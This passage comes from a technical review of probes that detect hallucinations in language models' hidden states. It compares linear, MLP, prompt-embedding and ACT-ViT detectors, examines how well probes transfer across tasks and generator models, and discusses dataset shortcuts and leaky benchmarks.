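Lee and colleagues also built 12 more complicated detectors, and none beat the linear probe's average of 0.952. They designed the 12 to test particular ideas about the hidden states, not to compete with the best published methods, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. They also tested some published methods, including CLAP from *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), which learns how to combine all the layers for each input. CLAP averaged 0.928. Several of the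 published methods were designed for text that a model generates itself, so these tests may have put them at a disadvantage.

### Most of the difference is a shift of the mean

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that hallucination mainly shifts the average hidden state. They subtracted the average for factual answers from the average for hallucinated ones to get a single direction. An answer's position along this direction alone detected hallucination with an AUROC of 0.834.

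The rest of the linear probe's 0.952 comes from using the other entries to cancel noise. Suppose hallucination raises only the first entry, but the topic of the text raises or lowers the first two entries by the same amount. Subtracting the second entry from the first removes the effect of the topic, so the second entry is useful even though hallucination doesn't change its average. A linear probe can do this subtraction, but a method that uses only the difference between the averages ignores the second entry.

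When Lee and colleagues removed the mean-shift direction, AUROC fell to 0.499. This result is mathematically guaranteed for a linear probe. During training, hallucinated examples push the weights towards their average hidden state, and correct examples push them away from theirs. If the two averages are equal and the classes are balanced, these effects cancel and the weights stay at zero. The experiment therefore can't rule out a non-linear signal, such as the change in spread described above. The near-tie between the MLP and the linear probe is better evidence against such a signal.

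Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using TruthfulQA in *The Confidence Manifold*. They projected each hidden state onto eight directions chosen using the labels, averaged the correct and incorrect answers separately, and scored each answer by which average was closer. The points equally distant from the two averages form a flat boundary, so this method is close to a linear probe with almost nothing to train.

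Across nine models, this method's AUROC ranged from 0.003 below to 0.020 above that of a linear probe using the same eight directions. A support vector machine with a curved boundary did worse than the linear probe on all nine. Using two or three averages per class, which would help if hallucinations formed separate clusters, lowered AUROC by 0.013 to 0.024.

However, in Cho and colleagues' main results, linear probes scored 0.02 to 0.08 higher than the two averages did on the same models. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the mean shift is the largest part of the signal but not all of it.

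All three studies used answers supplied by a dataset, which often come in matched right and wrong pairs. Hidden states may have a different geometry when the model writes the text itself. In a pilot test by Lee and colleagues, the mean-shift direction from supplied TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of only 0.477 on answers that Qwen2.5-7B generated. They suggest that the difference between supplied and generated answers explains why Liang and Wang found an advantage for MLPs. But Han and colleagues' non-linear classifier, XGBoost, had only a marginal advantage on claims from models' own long answers.

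A high score from an MLP is also weaker evidence about what the language model represents than a high score from a linear probe. Rathmayr and colleagues point out that a linear probe can recover only what the hidden states already encode linearly, while an MLP can compute the answer itself. This difference matters less to someone who only wants to catch errors.

### Prompt embedding probes

Another way to add capacity is to change the hidden state instead of the classifier. A LoRA probe does this by changing the model's weights, while Mrykhin and Malykh's prompt embedding probe (PEP) changes only the input. PEP adds a few extra vectors, which don't correspond to any word, to the token embeddings that enter the first layer:

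1. Insert M trainable vectors into the sequence of embeddings for the question and answer.
2. Run the sequence through the frozen language model. Later tokens attend to the inserted vectors, which changes their hidden states.
3. Apply a linear probe to the hidden state at the chosen layer and token.
4. Use the error to correct both the probe's weights and the inserted vectors.

If each vector has d entries, the number of trainable parameters is

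M × d + d + 1

With five inserted vectors, PEP has 24,577 parameters on Qwen3 8B, about six times as many as a linear probe. The classifier is still linear, but the inserted vectors affect the hidden state through all the non-linear layers below it.

The table gives AUROC for a linear probe, followed by a tuned PEP:

| Dataset | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.755 → 0.868 |
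| GSM8K | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.704 → 0.783 |
| MedQA | 0.514 → 0.519 | 0.700 → 0.734 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

PEP was reliably better in eight of the nine pairs. The exception was the smallest model on MedQA, where neither method did much better than guessing. A PEP applied before the model answered also beat a linear probe applied afterwards in eight of the nine pairs. Before the answer, a probe can estimate only how likely the model is to get the question wrong.

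Some of PEP's gain may come from leaving the linear probe's regularisation at its default. PEP's advantage on TriviaQA and MedQA grew with model size, which is what we would expect if the linear probe overfitted more on longer hidden states. Tuning the regularisation parameter C alone raised AUROC by about 0.1 for Rathmayr and colleagues' largest observer, which is as large as nearly any of PEP's gains. PEP may still be better than a well-tuned linear probe, but we can't tell by how much from this experiment. The advantage is also clearest on familiar data, and both methods did poorly on held-out datasets.

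### ACT-ViT

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, tried to avoid choosing a layer and token. They had found that the best layer and token varied between models even on the same dataset. On questions about film roles, the best position for Mistral 7B was the first answer token at layer 14. Using that position for Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5-7B lowered AUROC by about 0.07 compared with each model's best position.

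Their detector, ACT-ViT, treats the hidden states of a whole answer as an image, with layers as rows, tokens as columns and the entries of each hidden state as colour channels. For an answer of 512 tokens from a 50-layer model, this image takes up about 0.2 gigabytes. ACT-ViT shrinks it to 8 rows and 100 columns by dividing the grid into blocks and keeping the highest value of each entry in each block. A linear adapter, trained separately for each language model, then shortens the vectors to a common length. Finally, a vision transformer, a network developed for images, uses attention to combine information from different parts of the grid.

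They tested it on answers from three models to five datasets, 15 combinations in all. The linear baseline used the best layer, one of six token positions and one of five values of C, all chosen on held-out examples. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Training data | Mean AUROC | Beats the linear probe in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One combination | 0.825 | – |
| MLP on the shrunken grid | One combination | 0.792 | 1 of 15 |
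| ACT-ViT | One combination | 0.844 | 11 of 15 |
| ACT-ViT | All 15 | 0.855 | 14 of 15 |

The MLP's poor result shows that capacity alone isn't enough. Its input was the same grid that ACT-ViT uses, about 3.3 million numbers for a model with 4,096-entry hidden states, but it had only about 8,000 training answers. ACT-ViT processes different parts of the grid with the same weights, so it can learn from the same number of answers without overfitting as badly. Comparing ACT-ViT with a linear probe doesn't isolate the benefit of a non-linear probe, because ACT-ViT also uses far more of the hidden states. A linear probe on the hidden states averaged over all tokens would have been a useful addition.

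Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, also found that how a probe combines layers and tokens affects how well it detects hallucinations. They trained five non-linear probes on Llama 2 7B's answers to SQuAD questions. An MLP on the average of all layers and tokens had a test AUROC of 0.744, while a transformer that combined the tokens within each layer and then the layers reached 0.858. The simpler MLP also overfitted more, with an AUROC of 0.953 on the data used for training and model selection, compared with 0.895 for the transformer. They didn't test a linear probe, so the gain over a well-tuned one is unknown.

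### Does capacity remove settings or add them?

Each design changes which settings someone has to choose:

| Design | Settings removed | Settings added |
|---|---|---|
| MLP on one hidden state | None | Number and width of layers, dropout, learning rate, training time |
| Prompt embeddings | None | Number and position of embeddings, learning rate, training time |
| ACT-ViT | Layer and token position | Grid and patch size, depth and width of the network, dropout, weight decay, learning rate |
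| Average of linear probes from several layers | Exact layer | Number of layers |

The new settings can depend on the task too. For PEP, inserting the vectors at the beginning worked best in six of nine pairs, at the end in one, and at both ends in two. The best number of vectors also varied. Mrykhin and Malykh say that PEP does well without ideal settings, but that the best results still require tuning the layer, position and number of vectors.

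Each trial also takes longer. Training PEP with five vectors on Qwen3 8B took about 85 minutes on a high-end GPU for TriviaQA, and one run on Qwen3 32B for GSM8K took about 27 hours. A linear probe can reuse saved hidden states, but PEP has to run the text through the language model again whenever its vectors change. At 85 minutes per run, trying all 36 layers of Qwen3 8B would take 51 hours.

ACT-ViT takes less compute to train, but its search still takes much longer than a linear probe's. Bar-Shalom and colleagues searched 24 settings for each combination, and a single training run took 10 to 27 minutes. If every run took that long, one search would take 4 to 11 hours. The linear probe took two to six minutes. But a rough choice of grid may be good enough. On one dataset, ACT-ViT with a grid of only 4 by 20 trained in about a minute and still beat the linear probe by about 0.06.

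ACT-ViT can reduce the need for labels after training on other data. Once trained on 14 of the 15 model-dataset combinations, it needed only 1,000 labelled answers from the last one, Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, to beat a linear probe trained on all 10,000. Bar-Shalom and colleagues updated only the linear adapter for this test. But the 14 combinations included the other two models' answers to HotpotQA, so the dataset wasn't new to ACT-ViT. The result suggests that a large shared probe can save labelling when someone adds a model to a familiar task, but it is weaker evidence that the probe would do so for an entirely new task.

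All of these designs still require checking the threshold. If the main problem is choosing a layer, a simpler solution is Lee and colleagues' LayerMix, which averages linear probes from several layers. Using three, five or seven layers changed its AUROC by at most 0.002.

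## What happens when a probe is moved to another task or another model?

A probe usually loses much of its accuracy when the task changes, and in many experiments it does little better than guessing. It loses much less accuracy when a different model writes the text, provided that the hidden states still come from the model the probe was trained on.

The table gives AUROC for linear probes applied to new tasks without refitting. "Familiar text" means held-out examples of the kind used in training.

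| Study | Training data | New data | Familiar text | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | SQuAD | RAGTruth | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | GSM8K and MedQA | TriviaQA | not reported | 0.55 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | TriviaQA and GSM8K | MedQA | not reported | 0.51 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | TriviaQA and MedQA | GSM8K | not reported | 0.57 |
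| Rathmayr and colleagues | RAGTruth | HaluEval questions | 0.88–0.89 | 0.84–0.94 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | RAGTruth | HaluEval dialogue | 0.88–0.89 | 0.68–0.80 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | RAGTruth | HaluEval summaries | 0.88–0.89 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Long answers and trivia | HealthBench | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Long answers and trivia | MATH | 0.87 | 0.86 |

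The scores from Dubanowska and colleagues are for Llama 2 7B, those from Mrykhin and Malykh are for Gemma 3 12B, and those from Obeso and colleagues are for Llama-3.3-70B. The ranges from Rathmayr and colleagues cover four observers.

### Early evidence

In 2023, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* reported transfer tests on three tasks: summarising news articles, replying in a conversation using a supplied fact, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes. The probes combined predictions from every layer of Llama 2 13B to decide whether a response contained a hallucination. The table gives F1, and the random baseline flags responses at the rate that maximises its F1.

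| Test task | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.70 | 0.65 and 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.93 | 0.81 and 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 0.86 | 0.06 and 0.71 | 0.71 |

The transferred probes' fairly good scores on conversation are weak evidence of transfer, because about 70% of the replies contained a hallucination and flagging every reply would give an F1 of about 0.82. News summaries are an exception to the paper's conclusion that the probes don't transfer. Only 28% of the summaries contained a hallucination, yet the transferred probes scored within 0.05 of the probe trained on summaries.

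The summary probe had an F1 of 0.06 on restaurant descriptions. More than half of the descriptions contained a hallucination, so the probe almost certainly missed nearly all of the ones that did. But F1 depends on the threshold, so this result doesn't show whether the probe also ranked the descriptions badly.

Probes trained on artificial hallucinations, which people had made by editing reference summaries or source facts, did worse on the model's own mistakes than probes trained on natural ones. F1 was 0.66 instead of 0.75 on summaries, 0.83 instead of 0.94 on conversation, and 0.71 instead of 0.90 on restaurants, where it only matched the random baseline. A probe can therefore do worse when the source of the mistakes changes, even if the kind of text stays the same.

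*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports a similar failure for TruthfulQA. A probe trained and tuned only on that dataset averaged close to 50% accuracy, or chance, on eight other datasets.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, moved probes between ten datasets and measured AUROC instead of F1. They probed the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. Most transferred probes scored above 0.5, which is chance level, but they rarely beat a baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a token's probability.

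With Mistral 7B Instruct, this baseline reached 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.71 on maths problems. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.85 and 0.92. A transferred probe that scored 0.70 on TriviaQA would therefore be well above chance but worse than the baseline, which needs no training.

Orgad and colleagues' evaluation favored the transferred probes. They used the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, so only the weights came from another dataset. They also counted an AUROC of 0.40 as 0.60, the value that reversing the probe's scores would give, although a user without labels wouldn't know to reverse them. The results were still poor, which suggests that choosing the layer and token again is often not enough, and that the weights need refitting too.

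### Which tasks transfer to each other?

Orgad and colleagues found that probes did transfer within some groups of datasets. They transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles, all of which test recall of facts, and among three datasets that test common-sense reasoning. Transfer between TriviaQA and maths depended on which one was used for training, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

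Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern. They trained a linear probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six, which gives 42 transfers:

| Datasets | Content | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA | General factual questions | Good within the group |
| BioASQ | Biology questions | Isolated from the other groups |
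| GSM8K, SVAMP | Maths word problems | Isolated from the other groups |
| SQuAD | Questions about a supplied passage | Not part of the factual group |

In most transfers outside the factual group, the probe performed substantially worse than one trained on the test dataset. Azizian and colleagues tuned the regularisation by cross-validation, so a poor default setting doesn't explain the losses. Their main results are for the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B, but they got similar results with another layer, another token position and two other models.

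A dataset can look isolated in such a comparison even if transferred probes do fairly well on it, because the loss also depends on how good the dataset's own probe is. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), for example, the probes use the activations of individual neurons in Gemma 3 4B and give most neurons a weight of zero. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on BioASQ, which is useful in practice but 0.10 below the 0.969 of BioASQ's own probe.

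The reverse transfers were much weaker. On the two general datasets, the BioASQ probe scored 0.626 (TriviaQA) and 0.646 (NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions). The TriviaQA probe scored 0.811 on its own dataset, lower than the BioASQ probe did on BioASQ, but it reached 0.721 on NQ-Open, slightly more than the 0.702 of the probe trained there. A probe that scores very high on the dataset it was trained on may therefore still transfer poorly.

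In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested a similar type of probe on a more varied set of six tasks: trivia, legal rulings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. Across five models, mean AUROC was 0.783 on the training task and 0.563 on the others. The second average covers 150 combinations of model, training task and test task, so the drop isn't due to a single pair of tasks.

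Two features of the experiment could make the gap larger than it would be for ordinary hallucination probes. Vaddi and Vaddi labelled every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment or a missed security flaw, so the mistakes varied more than usual. They also selected each probe's neurons from hundreds of thousands of candidates using only 1,000 questions per task. When they retrained a probe with a different random seed, only about 47% of the neurons chosen in either run appeared in both. Some of the chosen neurons may therefore reflect chance patterns in the training questions.

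### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

RAGTruth and SQuAD both include questions about a supplied passage, so they seem similar enough for a probe to transfer between them. Dubanowska and colleagues trained logistic regression, the standard linear probe, on the hidden state of the last token in RAGTruth responses. They then applied it to the same model's answers to SQuAD questions, using the layer and settings that had worked best on RAGTruth.

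A probe trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.51 with Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.69 for a probe trained on SQuAD. Training only on RAGTruth's question-answering responses also gave 0.51, so the summaries and business descriptions in RAGTruth weren't the main problem. Probes trained on RAGTruth scored 0.50 on SQuAD with Llama 3 8B and 0.51 with Phi-3.5 Mini. Probes trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth scored 0.45 with Llama 2 7B and 0.54 with Llama 3 8B.

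The labelling rule changed along with the dataset. Human annotators marked unsupported text in RAGTruth, while Llama 3 70B compared each SQuAD answer with a reference answer. Some of the loss may come from this difference.

There is also reason to be cautious about the exact scores. In most of the results for logistic regression on Llama 2 7B, AUROC equals the reported recall to two decimal places. That would happen if Dubanowska and colleagues averaged recall over the two classes and calculated AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of the probe's scores:

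AUROC from yes-or-no predictions = (share of hallucinations flagged + share of correct answers not flagged) / 2

By this formula, a probe that flagged every answer would get (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, even if its scores ranked the answers perfectly. A low result could therefore come from a bad threshold rather than a bad ranking.

The results for SAPLMA, which was also trained on RAGTruth, suggest that the ranking really did fail. Its four versions, trained on different parts of RAGTruth or on all of it, had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.56 on SQuAD. The version with an AUROC of 0.44 caught every hallucination. If its AUROC had been computed from yes-or-no predictions, it would have been at least 0.5, so it must have been computed from the probe's scores.

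Dubanowska and colleagues also moved probes between the three tasks within RAGTruth. With Llama 2 7B, linear probes scored 0.45 to 0.56 on a new task, compared with only 0.56 to 0.60 on their own task. This test used the settings that worked best for the whole dataset. Scores on the original task were already low and had little room to fall, so this is weaker evidence than the transfer to SQuAD.

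Mrykhin and Malykh's experiment is a harder test, because their three datasets differ in both subject and form of answer. The researchers trained on two of them and tested on the third. The linear probe scored at most 0.57, and the prompt embedding probe, which also trains a few extra input vectors, did better in only two of the three tests:

| Held-out dataset | Linear probe | Prompt embedding probe |
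|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

Mrykhin and Malykh consider only the TriviaQA improvement clearly meaningful. Even that score, 0.625, is far below the 0.76 to 0.87 that both kinds of probe reached with Qwen3 models when trained and tested on TriviaQA.

### Partial successes

Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred much better. The probes were not trained on HealthBench, but the linear ones scored as well on its medical answers as on LongFact, with AUROCs of 0.86 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B. LoRA probes reached 0.90 and 0.91. The best uncertainty measure scored 0.67 with the smaller model and 0.65 with the larger one. The subject was new, but the answers were still long and the labels still marked details such as names and dates. Han and colleagues' probes also lost little when moved from LongFact claims to biographies.

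The MATH result is more surprising, because a maths solution can go wrong without containing a false name or date. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest token score. The table gives AUROC, with recall at 10% false positives in brackets:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.852 (58%) | 0.793 (40%) |
| Linear probe | 0.845 (57%) | 0.864 (69%) |
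| LoRA probe | 0.885 (69%) | 0.875 (65%) |

The linear probe clearly beat semantic entropy on the larger model but was no better on the smaller one, although it needed much less compute. The LoRA probe's advantage over the linear probe shrank on the larger model, and its recall was lower.

Solution length may account for part of the probes' success on MATH. Longer solutions tend to have a higher maximum token score, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. A probe could therefore rank solutions fairly well without detecting the mistakes.

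Obeso and colleagues also trained separate linear probes on long and short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, a probe trained only on LongFact scored less than 0.05 AUROC below a probe trained on trivia. On LongFact, a probe trained on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 below a probe trained on long answers. Training on more trivia questions improved its score but didn't close the gap.

That gap matters because short answers are much easier to label. Linear probes trained on long answers score about 0.85 on LongFact with this model, so a loss of 0.10 leaves a probe trained on trivia at about 0.75. That is about the same as perplexity, which scored 0.76 and needs no labels.

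Rathmayr and colleagues tested their RAGTruth probes on 30,000 examples from HaluEval. On questions, three of the four observers scored higher than they had on RAGTruth's questions. Scores on summaries were 0.64–0.70, which is 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth's summaries. Scores on dialogue also dropped, but RAGTruth contains no dialogue, so that drop is easier to understand.

Probes trained on RAGTruth did well on HaluEval's questions but failed on SQuAD's, perhaps partly because HaluEval's deliberate hallucinations are unusually easy to detect. The probes also differed. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the response and limited overfitting, while Dubanowska and colleagues used the last token. Testing the averaging probe on SQuAD would show how much of the difference in results comes from the probe and how much from the test data.

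### Changing the generator

There are two ways to move a probe to another model. Suppose someone has trained a probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. They could use it to check an answer from GPT-4 by running the answer through Llama and probing Llama's hidden states, so that only the model that generated the answer has changed. Or they could apply the probe's weights to the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B, which changes the probe's input completely.

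Probes work well on answers written by another model. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then tested it on answers from the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own answers. Training the probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own also made little difference, at most 0.02 in AUROC.

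Mrykhin and Malykh got a similar result on TriviaQA with Gemma 3 12B and three sizes of Qwen3. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the best detector for a given generator was usually the one built on Qwen3 32B, the largest model. The size of the detector's model therefore seemed to matter more than whether that model had written the answer. Obeso and colleagues also found that larger models made better detectors, although their larger models had more LoRA parameters to train, which may explain part of the advantage.

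*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* reports the same result for text based on sources. Llama 2 13B wrote the responses, but probes on the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 detected hallucinations in them about equally well.

Rathmayr and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether a probe must be trained on a generator's responses to work on that generator. They refitted the probe without responses from one of RAGTruth's six generators, keeping the number of training responses the same, and tested it on the omitted generator's responses. Averaged over the generators, AUROC was 0.002 to 0.004 higher when the generator was left out of training, which is effectively no change.

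In that test, all six models answered the same prompts, so the probe could still learn about the test prompts from the other five models' responses. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore ran a second test that also kept the test prompts out of training. The average change was −0.003, and the changes for individual generators ranged from −0.018 to +0.013. They conclude that leaving out a generator lowers performance by at most about 0.02.

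*CHORD* reports tests on five pairs of models in which an MLP trained on one model's hidden states was applied, with the same weights, to the other's. The MLP scored 0.47 to 0.52, while perplexity, which needs no training, scored about 0.63. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't test their probes this way, but they expect such transfers to fail.

### What this means for closed models

Outside users can't see the hidden states of closed models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic offer through an API, but they can run a closed model's answer, along with the question and any source documents, through an open-weight observer. With Rathmayr and colleagues' observers, this took 60 to 198 milliseconds per response on a data-centre GPU.

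Changing the generator lowers the probe's performance only slightly, so the training labels also don't have to come from the closed model's own answers. A user could train the probe on published data, such as RAGTruth or Obeso and colleagues' labelled answers, and keep a smaller set of the closed model's answers for testing.

The evidence on closed models is limited. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on responses from GPT-4 and 0.82 on responses from GPT-3.5, compared with an average of 0.86 over all six generators. Only 42 of the 450 GPT-4 responses contained hallucinations, so the GPT-4 score is uncertain. All six generators date from 2023, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder to detect.

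A small observer may do particularly badly on factual claims. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. They suggest that a larger model's text may contain facts that a smaller observer hasn't learned and therefore can't identify as true. This should matter less for answers based on supplied documents, because the evidence is in the observer's input.

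### What do the successful transfers have in common?

The transfers in which probes lost little performance usually left most of the task unchanged. When only the generator changes, the kinds of question and the labelling rule stay the same. From LongFact to HealthBench, the subject changes but the length of the answers and the kind of detail being labelled do not. The answers in the factual group's datasets are all short facts. By contrast, a move from TriviaQA to GSM8K changes the subject, the form of the answer and the kind of mistake.

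However, a shared task name doesn't reliably predict whether a probe will transfer. RAGTruth and HaluEval both contain summaries, but scores fell by at least 0.10 when probes trained on one were tested on the other. MATH is an exception in the other direction, because probes trained on names and dates worked there even though the subject, the kind of answer and the kind of mistake were all new.

Training on broader data may also help. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on several models' long answers on many topics, as well as on trivia. Probes also transferred better from general trivia to biology than the reverse. But breadth alone isn't enough. Dubanowska and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth, which covers three tasks and six generators, and those probes still failed on SQuAD.

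These comparisons can't show which difference between tasks matters most, because the studies also used different models, token positions and amounts of training data. The generator tests changed little besides the generator, so there is stronger evidence that a new generator only slightly reduces a probe's performance than there is for any rule about which tasks will transfer.

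## Why do probes fail on new tasks?

A probe can fail on a new task because it learned a shortcut in its training data, because different kinds of mistakes change the hidden states in different ways, or because it measures the model's confidence instead of its correctness. Shortcuts clearly inflate scores on some popular datasets. The evidence that different kinds of mistakes affect the hidden states differently is weaker than it looks. The confidence explanation accounts well for the errors that probes miss, but not for cases where a probe does no better than chance on a new task.

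### A shortcut in RAGTruth

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being about hallucination. In RAGTruth, the type of task is a large shortcut. The data-to-text task asks for a description of a business from data in JSON, a format that lists named fields and their values. In one hallucinated response, Llama 2 7B mentions free WiFi at a restaurant, although the data lists its WiFi as "no". Niu and colleagues report that, across all six generators, 69% of data-to-text responses contain a hallucination, compared with 29% of question-answering responses.

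Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. The rule uses no hidden states and can't tell a true description from a false one. Its AUROC follows from a few counts. The test set has 150 responses per model for each task, according to *CheckEmbed* (2024), a paper on another way of checking answers. For Llama 2 7B, the hallucination rates in the test set are 82%, 34.7% and 34%, which gives these numbers:

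| Task | Hallucinated | Correct | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 | Flags all |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | Flags none |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 | Flags none |
| Total | 226 | 224 | |

The rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and leaves 197 of the 224 correct ones unflagged (87.9%). Its AUROC, which for a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two percentages, is 0.712. On the same responses, SAPLMA scored 0.704, a linear probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.714, and two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.733 and 0.746. The rule did about as well on other models' responses, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.81 across seven models.

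The counts also show that ReDeEP's score comes mostly from comparing responses across tasks. AUROC compares every hallucinated response with every correct one, and 73% of these pairs contain responses from two different tasks. Within the tasks, the weaker version of ReDeEP had AUROCs of only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58, so it ranked about 55% of the within-task pairs correctly. To reach its overall score, it must have ranked about 80% of the cross-task pairs correctly. The rule ranks 79% of those pairs correctly, counting ties as half, just by recognising the task.

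A probe can easily recognise the task from hidden states. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama 2 7B's last layer to identify the JSON prompts, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0. Any hallucination probe trained on the whole dataset could therefore use the task as a shortcut, although the test doesn't show how much a particular probe relies on it.

A probe that mainly detects JSON would fail to transfer to SQuAD. SQuAD prompts contain no JSON, so the probe would give all the answers similar scores.

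But the JSON shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probes scored 0.64 to 0.69 within the three tasks, below their overall 0.80 but above chance. Rathmayr and colleagues' averaging probes also did well on RAGTruth's summaries alone. A probe trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering responses, which involve no JSON, still failed on SQuAD. That probe may have learned a less obvious shortcut, but nobody has identified one.

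### Benchmarks that give away the answer

Other benchmarks have a more basic problem in their prompts. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) audited 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of the datasets (HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical set and a legal set), the prompts contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a probe could score well by picking up differences between the two texts.

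To measure this, they built a baseline that compares the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers and uses no language model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, 0.71 on the medical set and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They also tested their own probe, DRIFT, which uses changes in hidden states between four layers of Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the usual format but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

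This is a good reason to doubt a high HaluEval score, but it doesn't show that every probe exploits the wording. The baseline needs the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval in the same audit, so it apparently didn't use the leaked answer. Researchers can avoid the leak by showing the model one answer at a time, although the hallucinated answers may still differ in style.

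Some probes also worked without the answer in the prompt. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several subjects, DRIFT and SAPLMA both reached 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged about 0.88 over 12 models. In the main results, the wording baseline scored 0.77, so the probes' advantage over wording alone is about 0.14. However, the paper says elsewhere that this baseline was at chance on this kind of data.

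Hussain and Kantarcioglu draw a much bleaker conclusion from RAGTruth. They say all 22 methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, but their own results list one at 0.78. They used only 500 RAGTruth responses and tested on 100 of them, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes did far better with many more training responses. The audit shows that probes can fail on RAGTruth with little training data, but it doesn't show that the hidden states lack a usable signal.

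### Negated sentences

SAPLMA's training statements were mostly simple affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this kind of probe on negated versions of the statements. Dubanowska and colleagues describe the accuracy as random, while Azizian and colleagues describe a loss of roughly 20%. Both descriptions could be right if accuracy started near 70%. The probe may have learned to detect sentences that are true and contain no negation.

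*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) suggests how this could happen. The paper measures two directions in the hidden states. A general direction separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they are negated. A polarity-dependent direction does the same for affirmative sentences but gives the opposite result for negated ones.

Suppose true affirmative sentences have a value of +1 along both directions and false ones have −1 along both. A probe trained only on these sentences can't distinguish between the two directions, so it might give them equal weight. A true negated sentence has +1 along the general direction and −1 along the other, while a false one has −1 and +1, so both add up to 0. The probe therefore gives every negated sentence the same score, even though the general direction alone would have separated the true ones from the false ones.

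The polarity-dependent direction matters most in the early layers. It fades by the middle layers, where the general direction dominates, so the failure depends partly on the layer. Adding negated sentences to the training data also separates the two directions, and Azizian and colleagues cite earlier work in which this helped. The negation failure is therefore better evidence of a gap in the training data than of a missing truth signal.

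### Do different mistakes leave different traces?

Azizian and colleagues argue that a model has a separate "geometry of truth" for each kind of task. They compared the weights of their seven linear probes using cosine similarity:

similarity = (w₁·w₂) / (length of w₁ × length of w₂)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, but it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, between which probes transfer well. Across all transfers, the correlation between similarity and transfer performance was 0.59, so similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in performance.

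They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to exactly zero. These probes detected wrong answers about as well as the ordinary ones. Each hidden state has 3,584 entries, and most pairs of probes had less than 15% overlap in the entries they used. The pairs that transferred well had more than 30% overlap.

These comparisons can exaggerate the differences between probes. Suppose two entries of the hidden state always have the same value. One probe could put all its weight on the first entry and another on the second. Their weights would have a similarity of 0 and no overlap, yet they would give every answer the same score. Real entries are often correlated, so which of them a sparse probe uses may be almost arbitrary. For example, Vaddi and Vaddi's sparse probes used many different neurons when retrained on the same task.

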